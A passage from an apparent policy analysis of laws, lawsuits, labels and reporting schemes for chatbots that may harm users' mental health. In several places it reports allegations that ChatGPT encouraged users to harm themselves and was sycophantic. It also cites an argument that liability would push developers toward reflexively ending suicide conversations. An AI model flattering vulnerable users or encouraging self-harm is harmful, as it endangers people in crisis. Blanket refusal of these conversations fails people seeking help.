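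In August 2025, Illinois passed a different kind of law, which prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work but not to make treatment decisions. The law would probably keep a product like Therabot off the market, although Therabot reduced symptoms of depression in a randomised trial. People in Illinois can still discuss their depression with ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't sell it as therapy, even though there is weaker evidence that ChatGPT helps.

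Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026. The House had approved the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis information and reminders to take breaks. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would bar minors from AI companions. The SAFE BOTs Act would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, including their benefits. But it would block state laws on the same matters, so researchers could no longer compare states with different rules.

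In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions and what they tell users and parents about the risks. Requiring this information is a sensible response to a weak signal because users keep access to the chatbots while the agency investigates.

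### Why do medical rules miss most chatbots?

The FDA regulates software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating depression. The European Union's definition of a medical device also depends on intent, as the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein (2026) notes in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution. Britain applies a similar test. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment must therefore provide evidence not required of a company with a general chatbot, even if far more people use the general one when they are depressed.

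Chatbots that make medical claims can reasonably be treated differently from those that don't, since a patient who believes that a chatbot is a proven treatment may give up another one. But the rule gives companies an incentive to avoid medical claims instead of testing their products. On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence it should require for mental health devices that use generative AI. It had not authorised any such devices at the time. The meeting could help the FDA judge future therapy chatbots, but it didn't bring general chatbots under the agency's control.

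The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a product is medical. It prohibits AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It also requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health that the AI directly or indirectly led to. That definition fits weak signals poorly, because in most cases of suspected harm nobody can establish whether a chatbot led to it.

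Few of these rules require anyone to find out whether they work:

| Rule | What triggers action | Will anyone measure the effects? |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law | The type of product; for a crisis referral, signs that a user is suicidal | Partly, through counts of referrals but not users' health |
| Illinois's therapy law | An offer of therapy without a licensed professional | The law requires no evaluation |
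| FTC orders of September 2025 | Concern about possible harm, without proof | The orders collect information, but they don't change the products |
| FDA device rules | The maker's intention to treat or diagnose an illness | Yes for individual devices, but not for general chatbots |
| EU AI Act | For the ban on manipulation, significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it; for reporting, a serious incident | The European Commission must review the Act, but not its effect on users' mental health specifically |

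Researchers could compare states that passed laws with states that didn't. But companies might make the same changes everywhere to avoid running several versions of a chatbot, which would weaken the comparison. States would learn more if they asked companies to introduce some of the changes at different times.

### Can a ban work like a recall?

Bernstein would regulate companion bots according to their effects on health, whatever their makers intended. Before launching a new bot, a company would have to show that the bot had working safeguards, did not encourage excessive use and did not replace human relationships. She proposes recalls for bots already in use.

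She argues that some bills usually described as bans, including the GUARD Act, already work this way. These bills would remove companion bots from the market for minors, but a company could return with a redesigned product. Manufacturers of cars and medical devices recall most faulty products voluntarily, in part because they know a regulator could force them to. A chatbot recall would be easier than most, since a developer can disable a harmful feature remotely, as carmakers now do with some software faults.

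Bernstein's best argument is that she expects a company that makes its chatbot less flattering to lose users to companies that don't. A rule that applies to every company removes that disadvantage and sets what she calls a safety floor. OpenAI's worry in October 2025 that its safer model wasn't connecting with users gives her argument some support.

She also argues that waiting makes later changes more painful, because users become attached to a product in the meantime. The trials by Kirk and colleagues support her point about attachment, which is a reason to decide early but not necessarily to choose the strictest option.

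The comparison with recalls is seriously flawed because the GUARD Act is much closer to a ban. A regulator normally recalls a particular product because it has a defect. The Act would bar minors from all AI companions, including any that good trials had shown to be safe. A company could serve minors again only with a product that was no longer a companion. A law that worked like a recall would name the dangerous behaviour, let companies test a corrected version with a limited number of users, and state what result would allow it back on the market.

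Bernstein supports limited testing, but her standard would be hard to meet. A study showing that a chatbot doesn't disrupt children's social development could take years, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. She also treats some harms as better established than they are. For example, she cites work by OpenAI and MIT as showing that heavy use increases loneliness, although it found only a correlation.

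Her answers to practical objections are mixed. If companies move abroad to escape the rules, she suggests making Apple and Google remove those companies' apps from American app stores. That would stop many casual users, but teenagers could still reach a chatbot through a website. She answers the objection that minors will get around age checks by saying that the aim is to exclude them by default, and that companies without proper checks would face a recall. The threat of a recall gives companies a reason to improve their checks, but it doesn't address the risk that teenagers who get around them will use worse products.

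No agency yet has the power to recall a companion bot. Bernstein suggests giving that power to the FDA, the FTC or a new body, without choosing among them.

### What could the lawsuits change?

Courts can order a company to change a product even if no regulator has the power to do so. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding better safeguards. On 14 October 2026, eight of those states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety, particularly to parents. The states also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

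Eight U.S. states are asking courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida made similar claims in June, so nine state courts could reach different conclusions about the same product. The eight newer suits are at an early stage.

Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the states are relying on consumer protection law. They may not have to prove that ChatGPT made anyone ill to show that OpenAI misled the public. Calling a product safe without having checked could be misleading whatever researchers later find. Some misleading claims are easier to test, such as the one in Pennsylvania's May lawsuit against Character.AI over a chatbot that presented itself as a psychiatrist. A court can check whether a credential is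 false without any research on mental health.

In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, which gives the states a recent success to build on. Meta promised stronger protections, then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the new suits by calling for policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company", Levy reports. Both companies have an obvious interest in saying this, but their statements fit Bernstein's argument that firms accept restrictions more easily when their rivals face them too.

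Families and individual users began suing earlier. On 3 February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases so that one court could handle the questions they share. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers' request discussed eight of the cases. Only five of those concerned deaths, and two of the people who died were minors. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) therefore seems to be wrong to describe all 12 as wrongful death cases.

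In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the coordinated cases against OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more private suits followed on 14 October, and the lawyers expect them to join the others. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families do not yet know whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

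These cases depend much more on causation than the states' suits do. In most civil cases, the person suing must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a chatbot raised the risk of suicide among its users by 10%. It would have caused about one in 11 of their suicides, so no family could use that statistic to show that it had probably caused their relative's death. They would need evidence from the conversations. A disturbing conversation might persuade a jury even if the chatbot prevented more deaths than it caused. Lawsuits are therefore a good way to expose terrible answers, but they don't reliably detect a small increase in risk across millions of people.

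Lawsuits can also make internal documents public, which would help close the gap between what developers and outsiders know. But liability rules may discourage companies from collecting the evidence. A federal judge, Richard Seeborg, recently refused to halt a separate wrongful death suit against OpenAI while the state cases continue. According to the Daily Journal, one of his reasons was that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a company knew about. If companies were liable only for known risks, they would have a reason not to look for others. California law limits this incentive by also holding them liable for risks they should have known about.

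### Would less liability make chatbots safer?

Miers and Yeh think that the threat of lawsuits will make chatbots worse at preventing suicide. Some users will die by suicide whatever a chatbot writes to them. If courts can blame the developer for any conversation that came before a death, they argue, its safest course is to end conversations about suicide or answer with a hotline number. The developer would also have less reason to invest in recognising suicidal users, because that work could increase its liability. They cite research suggesting that language models can detect some forms of distress that existing methods miss, and they fear that companies will abandon this work.

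They suggest that lawmakers consider protecting developers roughly as Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what users post. They also want public support for better detection of suicide risk, and they oppose giving chatbots the same duties that clinicians have to report patients.

The incentive is plausible, but there is little evidence that people responded to it, as with Khan and colleagues' claim about doctors' fear of lawsuits. OpenAI has so far mostly acted against this incentive. Since the Raine family sued, it has added parental controls, Trusted Contact and notes on earlier signs of danger, and the last two require it to detect more users who are suicidal. That doesn't prove that the lawsuits helped, and smaller companies might react differently.

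The argument is also stronger for some claims than for others. Holding a developer responsible whenever its chatbot fails to save someone would be unfair and would probably lead to the blunt responses that Miers and Yeh describe. But several of the lawsuits allege that ChatGPT encouraged users to harm themselves, and a developer can reduce its liability for that by training its chatbot not to encourage self-harm.

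Lawmakers could offer limited protection from liability to developers that test their safeguards, publish the results and promptly correct the problems they find. This would give companies a reason to look for harm without protecting those that ignore their own test results, as full immunity would. A developer that qualified would not be liable merely because a user in crisis had confided in its chatbot, but it could still be liable if the chatbot had encouraged that user to die. Courts would still have to decide difficult cases that fall between these two, such as a recent suit in which a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide.

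### A boxed warning for AI?

*AI needs a warning label before it's too late*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece written when OpenAI introduced parental controls, calls for a national law requiring a visible warning on every AI product. The warning would cover confident falsehoods, scams, deepfakes and the danger that AI will help with harmful requests. The piece compares the proposed label with the boxed warning on antidepressants, which it presents as an obvious success.

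When the evidence is weak, a label has the advantage that it leaves the product available, costs little, and lets adults make their own decisions. OpenAI's existing notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't indicate that long conversations might be risky for someone with a history of mania.

But the antidepressant warning is an awkward model, because treatment fell after it and there was little sign that doctors monitored patients more closely. The Examiner's version could work even less well. It would list several unrelated dangers without telling people what to do about any of them, and a person who is becoming manic has trouble judging their own risk.

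A more useful label might tell users to stop and talk to someone they trust if they have been sleeping very little and spending most of the night with a chatbot. It could also be written for relatives, who may notice a change first. Britain's new antidepressant leaflet takes a similar approach.

Several states already require a kind of label, a regular reminder that the chatbot is not human. The reminder addresses a belief that was common in the Human Line Project's reports, but it may not help much, because people with delusions tend to keep their beliefs despite evidence against them. Some lonely users might also find it upsetting.

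A legislature could require developers to test several labels on random groups of users before choosing one. The test should measure whether people sleep more and feel better with each label, and whether it scares away users who were getting useful help.

### What should a report of harm contain?

Proposals for reporting systems differ in who would file the reports. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which the MHRA runs, has collected reports of suspected drug reactions since 1964. It accepts reports from patients as well as clinicians and also covers medical devices, including software. A general chatbot usually isn't a medical device, so Britain would have to extend the scheme or build a similar one to cover chatbots.

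JCOTS puts more of the duty on companies. One of its options for Virginia would require them to report adverse incidents to two state health departments, including how often and why they referred users to crisis services and when a chatbot responded badly to a crisis. Companies would also summarise users' complaints each year. Separately, local mental health services would start recording crises associated with digital products, which would supply the data on health outcomes that companies usually lack.

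Bernstein would also require companies to report how people use companion bots, including how many hours they spend with them. She dismisses the complaint that this would be a burden, since companies already collect such data for their own purposes. That is convincing for hours of use, but companies don't have comparable records of users' health. She also asks whether organisations that provide chatbots to others, such as schools, should have to report what they notice.

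None of these proposals sets out a full reporting form. The weaknesses of the existing collections of cases suggest that a report should include:

- the chatbot, the version of the model and the date;
- what the chatbot wrote, with enough of the conversation to show the context;
- the user's age group and any earlier mental illness;
- other possible causes, such as lost sleep, drug use or a change in medication;
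- what happened to the user, and whether a clinician confirmed it.

The model version is especially important because if reports about one version rose after its release while reports about others didn't, investigators would have a specific lead. They would also need the number of people using each version, which only the developer can supply.

Deciding who should see the reports is difficult because conversations about mental health can identify people even without their names. One reasonable arrangement would give the regulator and approved researchers the full reports, give the developer a version without identifying details so that it could fix the problem, and give the public totals. The totals should come with the same caution that the FDA attaches to its database.

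Users might also fear that a report to a health department would lead to a visit from the police. A law could reduce that fear by barring officials from using the reports to identify or contact individual users, and companies would have to explain this clearly.

JCOTS also proposes checking after one year whether the reports contain useful information. Few of the other measures include such a review. A reporting system can easily produce thousands of forms that nobody learns from, and a fixed review date would give legislators a chance to change the questions or end the scheme.

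### Who should make which decision?

Developers are best placed to make small, reversible changes, since waiting for a regulator's permission to make a chatbot less sycophantic would only cause delay. But outsiders need to see the test results, or they can't tell whether a developer acted on the evidence or on its commercial interests.

Decisions about setting age limits and withdrawing established models are harder to leave to developers, because a mistake could hurt many people and the company's interests could bias it for or against acting. An independent body could set the standard of evidence in advance, as in the graded scheme, and require the developer to follow up with the people who lose access.

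That body would need staff who understand both psychiatry and language models, and the legal power to demand data. The FDA has the clinical expertise but limited authority over general chatbots, while the FTC can demand information but isn't a health agency. The gap is wider at the state level. JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to enforce the law it recommends.
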